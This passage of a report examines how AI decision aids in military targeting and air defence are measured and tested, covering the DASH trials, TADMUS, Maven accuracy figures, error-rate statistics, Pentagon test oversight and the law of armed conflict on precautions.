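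This account depends on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CENTCOM did not immediately comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. A boarding might not have led to fighting, but sending armed Americans onto a Chinese ship by mistake would have been dangerous.

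Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. The reported facts fit, since the analyst passed on a machine's wrong answer. But nobody has reported how much time the analyst had or what he or she checked, so the case isn't evidence that haste caused the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that intelligence officers passed on badly sourced claims long before they had chatbots. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in a conclusion while seeing less of where it came from.

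Two days before CNN's report, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several people presumably had to approve the boarding, and no one caught the false report until someone went back to the original intelligence. There was time to check because the ship was slow and the boarding party had not yet reached it. After a cruise missile hits a building, the same check can only show what went wrong.

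## How is success under time pressure measured, and what have trials found?

The speed of a decision is easier to report than its accuracy, which can be judged only against a known correct answer. In a simulation, the designers know which radar contacts are missiles and which plans would fail, so they can measure both speed and accuracy. In a war, commanders know at once how fast they acted, but they may not discover a mistake for months.

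### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to decision | Seconds or minutes until someone chooses | Whether the choice was right |
| Number of options | Plans that a crew or a tool produces | How many are near-duplicates or would fail, and how long they take to read |
| Share of plans that are workable | Plans that evaluators think a force could carry out | Whether the target is the right one |
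| Share of threats stopped | Attackers that the crew engaged successfully | Harmless aircraft that the crew also engaged |
| Wrongful engagements | Attacks on the wrong thing | Missed threats |
| Operator workload | How busy or strained people are | Whether they still check the machine's advice |
| Trust | How willing people are to rely on the tool | Whether the tool deserves it |

An average time can mislead, even as a measure of speed. For air defence, the share of decisions made inside the decision window is more useful. In an invented example, one tool always takes 20 seconds, while another takes 5 seconds nine times out of ten and 100 seconds the tenth time. The second tool is faster on average, at 14.5 seconds, but if the window is 30 seconds, it is too late for one contact in ten, and the first tool is never late.

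Counts of threats stopped and wrongful engagements can only be interpreted together, because a crew that fires at everything will stop more missiles. Workload is also an ambiguous measure. An operator may feel less strained because the software has taken over tedious calculations, or because the operator has stopped checking it.

Operators' trust in a tool should match its accuracy. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which a pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. If he was wrong, he gave up whatever help it could have given. The Air Force therefore has reason to worry about too little trust as well as too much. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine,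 training and permissions.

### The first two DASH trials

The US Air Force's main recent trials are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 trials tested tools for one of them.

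In April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives the Air Force's initial results. With AI, staff made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, and the machines made about as many errors as people. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the staff used the AI only in the second scenario.

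Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the trial, said it showed how machine support can improve the quality of decisions (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, 2025). The published figures show more good answers and a similar error level, but not that the staff's final choices were better.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested how well software could choose weapons for a target that someone had already identified. The software had to rank the best combinations of available aircraft, ships, missiles and jammers. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

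The size of the speed-up depends on how it is calculated. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes. Breaking Defense counted plans per minute instead, which makes the machines about 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, put the speed-up at only 16 times in a statement to DefenseScoop, which published *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He didn't explain how he had calculated it.

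Some of the machines' plans would have failed. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, told The War Zone about a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, though clouds could keep the weapon from detecting its target. Such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones because a reviewer has to know the weapon and check the forecast. Claude blamed the errors on the short time for coding and said that people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

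Ohlund said that the software's error rate was similar to people's. The two statements are compatible if the staff's plans also failed fairly often. But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did, so at the same error rate it would also produce 30 times as many bad ones.

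Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one company, about 70% of the recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem would be faulty. Nobody could read all 300 in time, so the useful measure would be how often the solutions at the top of the list were valid.

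Checking also uses up some of the time saved. If an officer needed one minute to check each plan (an invented figure), producing and checking all ten of the AI's plans would take just over ten minutes, compared with the staff's 16 minutes for three. Checking only the top plan would bring the total to 68 seconds, but the officer would then depend on the machine's ranking.

### DASH 3

The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, had to include a route and supporting aircraft for refuelling, surveillance and suppressing air defences. Seven software teams took part, with American, Canadian and British operators.

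Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable.

The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Henley gives no figures for the other tools and doesn't report how many plans the evaluators scored. These details matter because the best of several scores is partly luck. If, to use invented numbers, all seven tools had a true accuracy of 85% and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, there would be a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or better. Testing the top tool again on new problems would show how much of its lead was real.

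Preparation also explains part of the lead. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the winning company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. A military that bought the tool would have to repeat that work whenever its data changed, perhaps in a hurry.

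The people were working outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. The people and the machines started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

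The test is still fair, because officers in a large war may well have to combine weapons they have never used, and a machine that can draw on every entry in a spreadsheet would then be valuable. But the 48% reflects a gap in training as well as the limits of human planners. A staff sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Trained specialists might have done much better, and the Air Force could test this by giving them the same problems.

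The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Weather had caused the error that General Claude described after DASH 2, so the 97% is weak evidence that the newer tools would avoid that error. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning answers an AI model makes up. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

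Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme, and the decision to fire comes later. A workable plan can also lead to a wrongful engagement. If the Minab school had been listed in the scenario as a naval building, a plan that sent the right missile by a safe route would have counted as a success. DASH 2 likewise started with targets that someone had already identified, so neither trial tested the kind of mistake that did the most harm in Iran.

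The headline figures measure what the software produced, not what people achieved with it. The Department of War says the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, and researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork. In several of the laboratory experiments on machine advice, people using an aid did worse than the aid alone, so people using a tool that is right 97% of the time may be right less often.

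Operators came to trust the tools during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, found that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", which she considered a good starting point. Working from such a draft is sensible when there is time to finish it, but with only seconds left she would have to find the missing 20% quickly or approve the plan as it stood.

Officers also describe the human role in ways that differ from common usage. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human "on the loop" makes the final decisions after receiving recommendations that the computer has sorted and ranked. This describes a human who approves actions, but the phrase usually means one who can veto them. Readers could therefore misunderstand what a trial tested if its report uses the phrase without explaining it.

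### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH. One recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, but could do five or six in that time with the tool. This is one officer's account, and his team also had a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that analysts were still working on the data, but that early trends showed a large gain in speed. Neither article gives an accuracy figure.

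Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence, because a later tool may build on an earlier one's mistake. If three hypothetical tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and no tool corrects another, all three will be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, the figure is 91%. Separate scores from the earlier DASH trials therefore can't be applied to the whole chain.

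The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated plans, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Software measured how the work progressed in each run, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. The article gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

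Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score. Two experienced officers evaluating a risky plan might disagree about whether it was workable, so the trial would need to report how often its evaluators agreed.

| Trial | People without AI | With AI, or AI alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
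| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's; about 70% of one company's recommendations valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% of plans workable for the best tool; 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account | No figure in the published accounts |
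| DASH, July 2026 | No figure in the published account | No figure in the published account | No figure in the published account |

### TADMUS

Decades before the DASH trials, the US Navy tested crews on whether an approaching aircraft was an attacker or an airliner, which the DASH trials did not do. The Navy's programme was called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It is usually described as a response to the Vincennes disaster, but *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the attack on the Stark as a second reason. The Navy wanted to help crews avoid both wrongful engagements and missed threats.

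The researchers deliberately made their scenarios ambiguous. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treated an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. A crew with complete data would weigh about a dozen such clues, none of them decisive, and might have to do this for several aircraft at once, which is more than people can hold in memory.

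In early tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers periodically lost track of the situation. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, which identify radar contacts. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, an error the crew of the Vincennes had also made in its reports. Some also kept their first assessment of a contact despite new information.

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the display they built in response. They chose to make the existing data easier to use rather than automate the decision. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with its assumptions. If an aircraft was judged a threat only on the assumption that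 it carried a weapon, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look.

Eight expert teams then tested the display in a simulated warship command centre. The test focused on the captain and the officer who directs the fighting. Each team completed four scenarios, two with the new display and two without, making 32 runs in total. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition, which makes the comparison stronger than the one in DASH 1.

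They measured several things besides speed:

- **Awareness.** At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway.
- **Action.** Experts judged whether teams followed the rules of engagement. With the display, teams were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.
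- **Communication.** Teams spent less time asking each other for basic data. About a fifth of all messages served to clear up confusion, and the display reduced questions about such things as an aircraft's speed, height or identity.
- **Use and opinion.** Observers found the officers looking at the display in 66% of the checks they made each minute. The officers rated its usefulness at almost 6 out of 7.

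The display made no difference to how often teams warned a contact or aimed a radar at it. Several experts objected to this measure because these actions can be provocative, and a captain who understands the situation may rightly hold back. The same count could therefore reflect either hesitation or good judgement.

Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, although the programme was prompted by the Vincennes shooting down an airliner. Officers rated the panel of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but these ratings are opinions, not a measured error rate. More defensive action against real threats is good unless crews also become readier to fire at everything else. Awareness also improved, which makes such a shift less likely, but the published results can't rule it out.

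The experiment also tested the whole display at once, so it couldn't show which panel helped. The researchers redesigned the display afterwards. Two years later, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, wrote that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned the programme's last stage around combining decision support with training.

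TADMUS focused less on speed than DASH did and more on crews' understanding. Its method would suit a test of today's AI tools. Each experienced crew would handle ambiguous contacts both with and without the tool, and outside experts would judge what the crew noticed and did. Researchers would only need to add a count of the harmless aircraft engaged.

### Maven's recognition accuracy

Software has to recognise targets before it can rank them. In 2024 figures cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions.

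AI models have improved greatly since 2024, and Maven has changed too, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating how well it recognised targets in Iran. No newer comparison appears to be public. Maven would probably score higher now, given the improvement in other AI systems, but that improvement can't establish how well it recognises a vehicle under a net in a blurred image.

The old figures are still a useful example of how to report accuracy because they include a human score for comparison and a separate score for bad conditions. A single average would not have shown the drop to below 30%, and an officer relying on the software in snow or fog would have expected it to be right twice as often as it was.

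The meaning of a recognition or error rate depends on its denominator. The share of tanks that software finds helps estimate how many threats it misses, but assessing the risk of wrongful engagements requires knowing what share of its "tank" labels are wrong.

### Speed as an official measure

In a January 2026 memorandum on military AI, the Department of War ordered its digital and AI office to set measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects. These measures are to be a focus of monthly reports to the deputy secretary. The office must also rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

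One of the seven projects, Agent Network, covers AI for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Here, deployment velocity presumably means how soon a tool reaches its users. The memorandum doesn't define cycle time, which could mean how fast a unit gets from information to action or how fast developers update the software. If it means how fast a unit acts, the Pentagon would be scoring the project on how much it shortens decisions about the use of force.

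The memorandum requires the office to track how much people use each system and its impact on missions, and bases future funding mainly on the results. The office could define impact to include accuracy and civilian harm. Usage is easier to count, but it rises whether officers consult a tool carefully or approve whatever it recommends.

The memorandum argues for speed on the expectation that small teams will give operators tools, collect feedback within days and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, speed eventually improves accuracy because developers learn from use. The trials offer some support. At MASH, the Air Force laboratory's lead saw a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week, after developers had responded to operators' comments.

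The trials also give some support to critics such as Abou-Elias and Hartung, who want reliability to count for more than adoption. General Claude accepted a two-week sprint for an experiment, but said that tools for real use would take longer to build. Developers in Las Vegas sat beside the operators and heard about errors within minutes. After the Minab strike, the investigators' findings reached only a handful of officers, and developers can't use fast updates to correct a mistake they never hear about.

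Both arguments depend on which numbers the monthly reports contain. In DASH 2, one correction would have raised the share of a company's recommendations that were valid from about 70% to more than 90%. If making and testing that correction delayed the tool by a month, the project would score worse on deployment velocity. The improvement would appear in the report only if it also gave the share of recommendations that were wrong.

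## Can a trial show that fatal errors are rare enough?

A score like the 97% from DASH 3 can show that a planning tool is useful. It takes far more trials to show that a weapon almost never attacks an airliner or a school, because even a fairly dangerous system gets most cases right.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a fatal error in a share *p* of its decisions, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can then ask how high *p* would have to be for such a clean run to happen only one time in 20:

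(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without an error, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because if the true rate were 1% or more, a run like that would happen at most 5% of the time. After 3,000 trials without an error, they can claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

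The table applies the same method to other results. For scale, the last column shows how many errors the upper limit would allow among 13,000 targets, roughly the number in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. These figures are not estimates of the errors made in that campaign.

| Trials | Errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors at that rate among 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
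| 60 | 0 | 5% | 650 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 130 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 270 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

Two errors in 300 trials is an observed error rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could still be about 2%. Similarly, a tool that gets 97 out of 100 cases right could have a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% that the testers want to rule out, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If its true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, the chance is 74%. Testers can allow an error or two, but then they need more trials to support the same claim.

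Patriot made two wrongful engagements in 41,000 coalition flights in 2003, or one for every 20,500. To show in advance that the rate would be no worse than that, the Army would have needed about 61,000 trials without a wrongful engagement, more than all the coalition flights in the war. Even after the war, this record was compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000.

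### What the trials leave out

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. But tests often repeat similar scenes. Suppose a test runs each of 20 scenes 15 times, for 300 runs in total. Software that handles a scene correctly once will probably do so the other 14 times. The test is therefore closer to 20 trials than 300 as evidence about new scenes, and 20 trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 14%.

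A test can reveal wrongful engagements only if it includes things the system shouldn't attack. In another invented trial, an air-defence system faces 290 missiles and 10 airliners and gets every one right. This result supports the claim that its missed-threat rate is below about 1%, but only that its wrongful-engagement rate is below 26%. A trial without airliners would provide no evidence about the risk to them.

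Official testers have concentrated on representing the enemy. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the latest annual report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), calls for more realistic stand-ins for hostile aircraft and missiles. It also calls for neutral traffic on the ranges for cyber tests, but doesn't mention airliners for air-defence tests. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft for testing how well air-defence systems track and identify targets, so it has to borrow them from the other services.

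Crews in a trial are also probably more alert than a crew in its third quiet week, because they know that something will happen soon and that evaluators are watching. Their equipment may be in better order too. Technicians preparing USS Gettysburg for a scheduled test, for example, might well have repaired its faulty identification equipment.

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a system fails. If a system fails in one of every 1,000 situations and testers choose situations at random, they will measure an error rate of 0.1%. An enemy who can create such a situation at will may make the system fail almost every time. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, warns in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that neither the Pentagon's manual for testing AI nor the latest defence authorisation law requires deliberate attacks on an AI model as a formal stage of testing. A system could therefore pass its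 tests and still be easy to fool.

### Checking simulations against live trials

Simulations can provide thousands of trials cheaply, including raids too large or dangerous to stage. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E acknowledges that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible", but wants testers to compare simulated predictions with physical test results.

In a typical comparison, testers fly a real target past a real radar and record where everything was. They give the simulation the same starting conditions and see whether it predicts the same result. If it doesn't, engineers correct the simulation and try it on fresh trials, because a simulation adjusted to fit old results will naturally match them. An official then approves the simulation for a particular use.

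Testers can also mix the two methods, using real aircraft and ground systems while a computer calculates the effect of simulated shots. This lets them test, without endangering a pilot, whether a crew would fire at a friendly jet. DOT&E wants the services to connect more aircraft, ships and sensors to such tests.

A few live trials that agree with a simulation can't confirm that errors are rare. Suppose a simulation predicts wrongful engagements in 0.1% of cases, and ten live trials then produce none. A system with a true rate of 10% would still have a 35% chance of producing none in ten trials. Running the simulation a million times would make the 0.1% estimate more precise without making it more likely to hold for the real weapon.

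Checking a simulation against live trials is hardest for the scenarios that most need simulating. DOT&E says the Joint Simulation Environment made an adequate test of the F-35 fighter possible because it could surround the aircraft with more threats than testers could assemble in the open air. Testers therefore had no live trial of those scenarios to check the simulation against.

Air defence has several such gaps, according to DOT&E's chapter on resources:

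- The Navy's supersonic target drone can't yet imitate the evasive manoeuvres or steep dives of some anti-ship missiles.
- The Navy needs a way to test against missiles that approach below the speed of sound and then accelerate past it.
- Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.
- The crewless ship that the Navy uses to test close-in defences is nearing the end of its life.
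- Funding for a detailed simulation of the whole missile-defence system ended in fiscal year 2024.

DOT&E adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than testers can build and validate models of them. A simulation may therefore misrepresent the missile a crew will face, even if it models last decade's missile accurately.

### New models and old results

AI is harder to test than older software, whose rules engineers can read. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that the methods are still emerging.

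One reason is that AI can fail when conditions change in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It might do badly in the tropics. Adjusting it repeatedly until it passed the European tests could make this worse, because the changes would suit it to those tests at the expense of its performance elsewhere.

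The Pentagon's manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model can't pass just because it was trained on the test examples. But Courtney found no joint standard for how many trials are enough or which statistical methods are valid. Each service sets its own standards, so one might accept evidence that another would reject.

The Department of War's January 2026 memorandum calls for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release, which makes the statistical problem harder. A new model may fail on cases that its predecessor handled correctly, so 3,000 clean trials of the old model don't establish an error rate for the new one. If a new model arrived every month, testers would need 100 clean trials a day to support the claim that each model's error rate is below 0.1%.

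Spreading the same effort over a year doesn't solve this. Suppose testers run 250 trials on each of 12 monthly versions without an error. The 3,000 trials support an average error rate below 0.1% across the versions. But the newest version, which is the one in use, has had 250 trials, and those support only a rate below 1.2%.

Testers can save some of this work by rerunning the old cases, which software can do in minutes. If both versions classify the same 3,000 stored images correctly, the new one probably hasn't lost much ability on images of that kind. But the more often developers see the results of a fixed test, the more likely they are to tune the model to it. Stored images also can't show how people will react to the new model's mistakes, which may be less obvious than the old one's.

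Existing procedures take much longer than 30 days. Courtney writes that approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. Much of that time is spent certifying the software for the network, so shortening the process wouldn't necessarily reduce the evidence about wrong targets. The memorandum's board for removing barriers can waive some requirements case by case, but it doesn't create a faster way to gather that evidence.

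Courtney proposes matching the checks to the risk. Office chatbots would get automated approval within 72 hours, and tools that support missions would get a 15-day review. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full process, in which developers must argue from test evidence that the system is trustworthy for a particular use. This seems sensible, except that he puts aids for intelligence analysis in the 15-day group. The false report about the Chinese ship began with an analyst's question to a chatbot, so an error from a tool that never selects a target can still lead armed people to the wrong place.

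In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes orders to bring in the most advanced models rapidly and to ensure that AI in use is robust and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models but names no office to provide that assurance and directs no funding to it. They also warn that haste could slow adoption, because operators stop using a model if it fails in ways nobody told them about.

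The memorandum does ask for a plan within 90 days that includes a test range for national security AI, according to *Harden It or Ship It*, a summary by the law firm Ward & Berry. The number of AI suppliers with access to the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the department hasn't expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

### American testing capacity

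In January 2025, before the recent cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported DOT&E's own assessment that testers already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies.

Four months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed staff and any work that the law didn't require. He said this would save $300 million a year and remove redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, lists only 89 posts by department before the cut but also shows 30 afterwards. By January 2026 there were 45.

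The number of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office dropped the Upgraded Early Warning Radar, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs*. False alarms from the warning system in 1979 and 1980 show why independent tests of such equipment matter.

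The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This is testimony about a risk, not a count of faulty weapons, and the services still run their own tests. But DOT&E's job is to check those tests independently, which is harder with fewer specialists.

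Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. It had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Staff feared that the armed services might use the route to avoid some tests.

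The reasons for the cuts are disputed. Hegseth gave his in a memorandum. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who believed that part of the motive was DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's proposed missile shield.

The public can also see less of the evidence. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E took its public reports off its website, which the Pentagon called a security measure. The watchdog group POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and published links to them.

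AI policy is short of staff too. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Some reforms could produce better evidence with fewer people. DOT&E wants to combine contractors' tests, government tests and data from early use, so that each trial serves several purposes. In a review of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as a design changes. The Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part, and rejected one. Congress has also ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, but Courtney notes that it isn't due until June 2027, well after the department's leading AI projects are meant to be running.

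### Fielding a system before the evidence is complete

Waiting for more trials can also lead to deaths. Suppose people misidentify 5% of contacts and a new system would misidentify 1% (both numbers are invented). If a force makes 1,000 identifications a month, six more months of testing would mean 240 extra errors. Supporters of early fielding can argue that the system only needs to be better than the people it would assist or replace. Showing that takes much less evidence, since 60 trials without an error would support a rate below 5%.

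They can add that combat exposes faults that no test range reproduces. The January memorandum describes a process in which failure "accelerates learning and improvement", and directs officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Past incidents lend this argument some support, since the Army and the Navy both made changes after their crews fired on friendly jets, but three airmen died before the Army made its changes.

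Even if testers find the same average error rate for the system and for people on equally hard cases, software can do more damage because its mistakes are less independent. A tired officer may misread one file, but a fault in a shared model or database can produce the same wrong answer in every headquarters on the same day.

Combat data also leave out errors that nobody discovers. If investigators found only one in five wrongful engagements, to take a hypothetical figure, 3,000 strikes with no discovered errors would support an error rate below 0.5%, rather than the 0.1% they would support if every error were found. The strike on the Minab school came to light because so many children died in a building that was easy to identify, but a strike on the wrong house might stay in the records as a success.

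The case for early fielding is strongest when the enemy imposes the time pressure and the current defence is poor. A ship that can't stop a new kind of missile may be safer with a partly tested system than with none. The case is weaker in a planned bombing campaign, because commanders can keep using the older method, or attack fewer targets a day, while the tests continue.

The system can also be tested in real operations without being given any authority, by running silently beside the crew and recording what it would have recommended. A warship near a busy air route could gather thousands of airliner tracks this way, which would supply the harmless aircraft that test ranges usually lack. Tracking 3,000 different airliners without labelling one a threat would support a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for airliners on that route in peacetime. These data would provide almost no evidence about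 missiles, and none about how the crew would respond to the system's advice, because they wouldn't see it.

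## What do law and policy require when there is little time?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take care, and how much care depends partly on how much time they have. It sets no permitted error rate. If testers could show that an air-defence system attacks one airliner in every 10,000 it tracks, a military lawyer would have no legal limit to compare that figure with.

### The attacker's duties

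The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined it, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state. Four of them bear on error:

- Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects.
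- Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and call off the attack if it turns out not to be.
- In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. They must also presume that a school or a house is not in military use.

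These rules cover only some of the mistakes crews make. They protect civilians but not an ally's pilots, so the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was accountable under its rules of engagement rather than the rule of distinction. They also do not penalise a crew for missing a threat.

A wrongful engagement isn't always unlawful. Lawyers judge the decision by the information the attacker had, or should have obtained, at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a violation, even if it kills many people.

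The presumption of civilian status works like a high threshold for firing, but governments disagree about how high it is. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applied only if "substantial doubt" remained after the commander had assessed the information, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On that reading, a ship's captain who fears a missile may fire on weaker evidence than an officer planning a raid. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected the presumption altogether. It now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

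### What is feasible in a few seconds?

Governments commonly define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The time available is one of those circumstances. A captain with 15 seconds to decide can send an identification query but can't wait for a fighter pilot to inspect the aircraft. An officer planning next week's strike on a building can compare satellite images, search public maps and ask a second analyst, so the same duty requires much more of that officer.

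During the 1999 Kosovo war, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. According to NATO, a passenger train came into the crew's view less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb away. The aircraft then came round and released a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal regarded the bridge as a lawful target and did not think the crew had aimed at the train. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but they recommended against an investigation.

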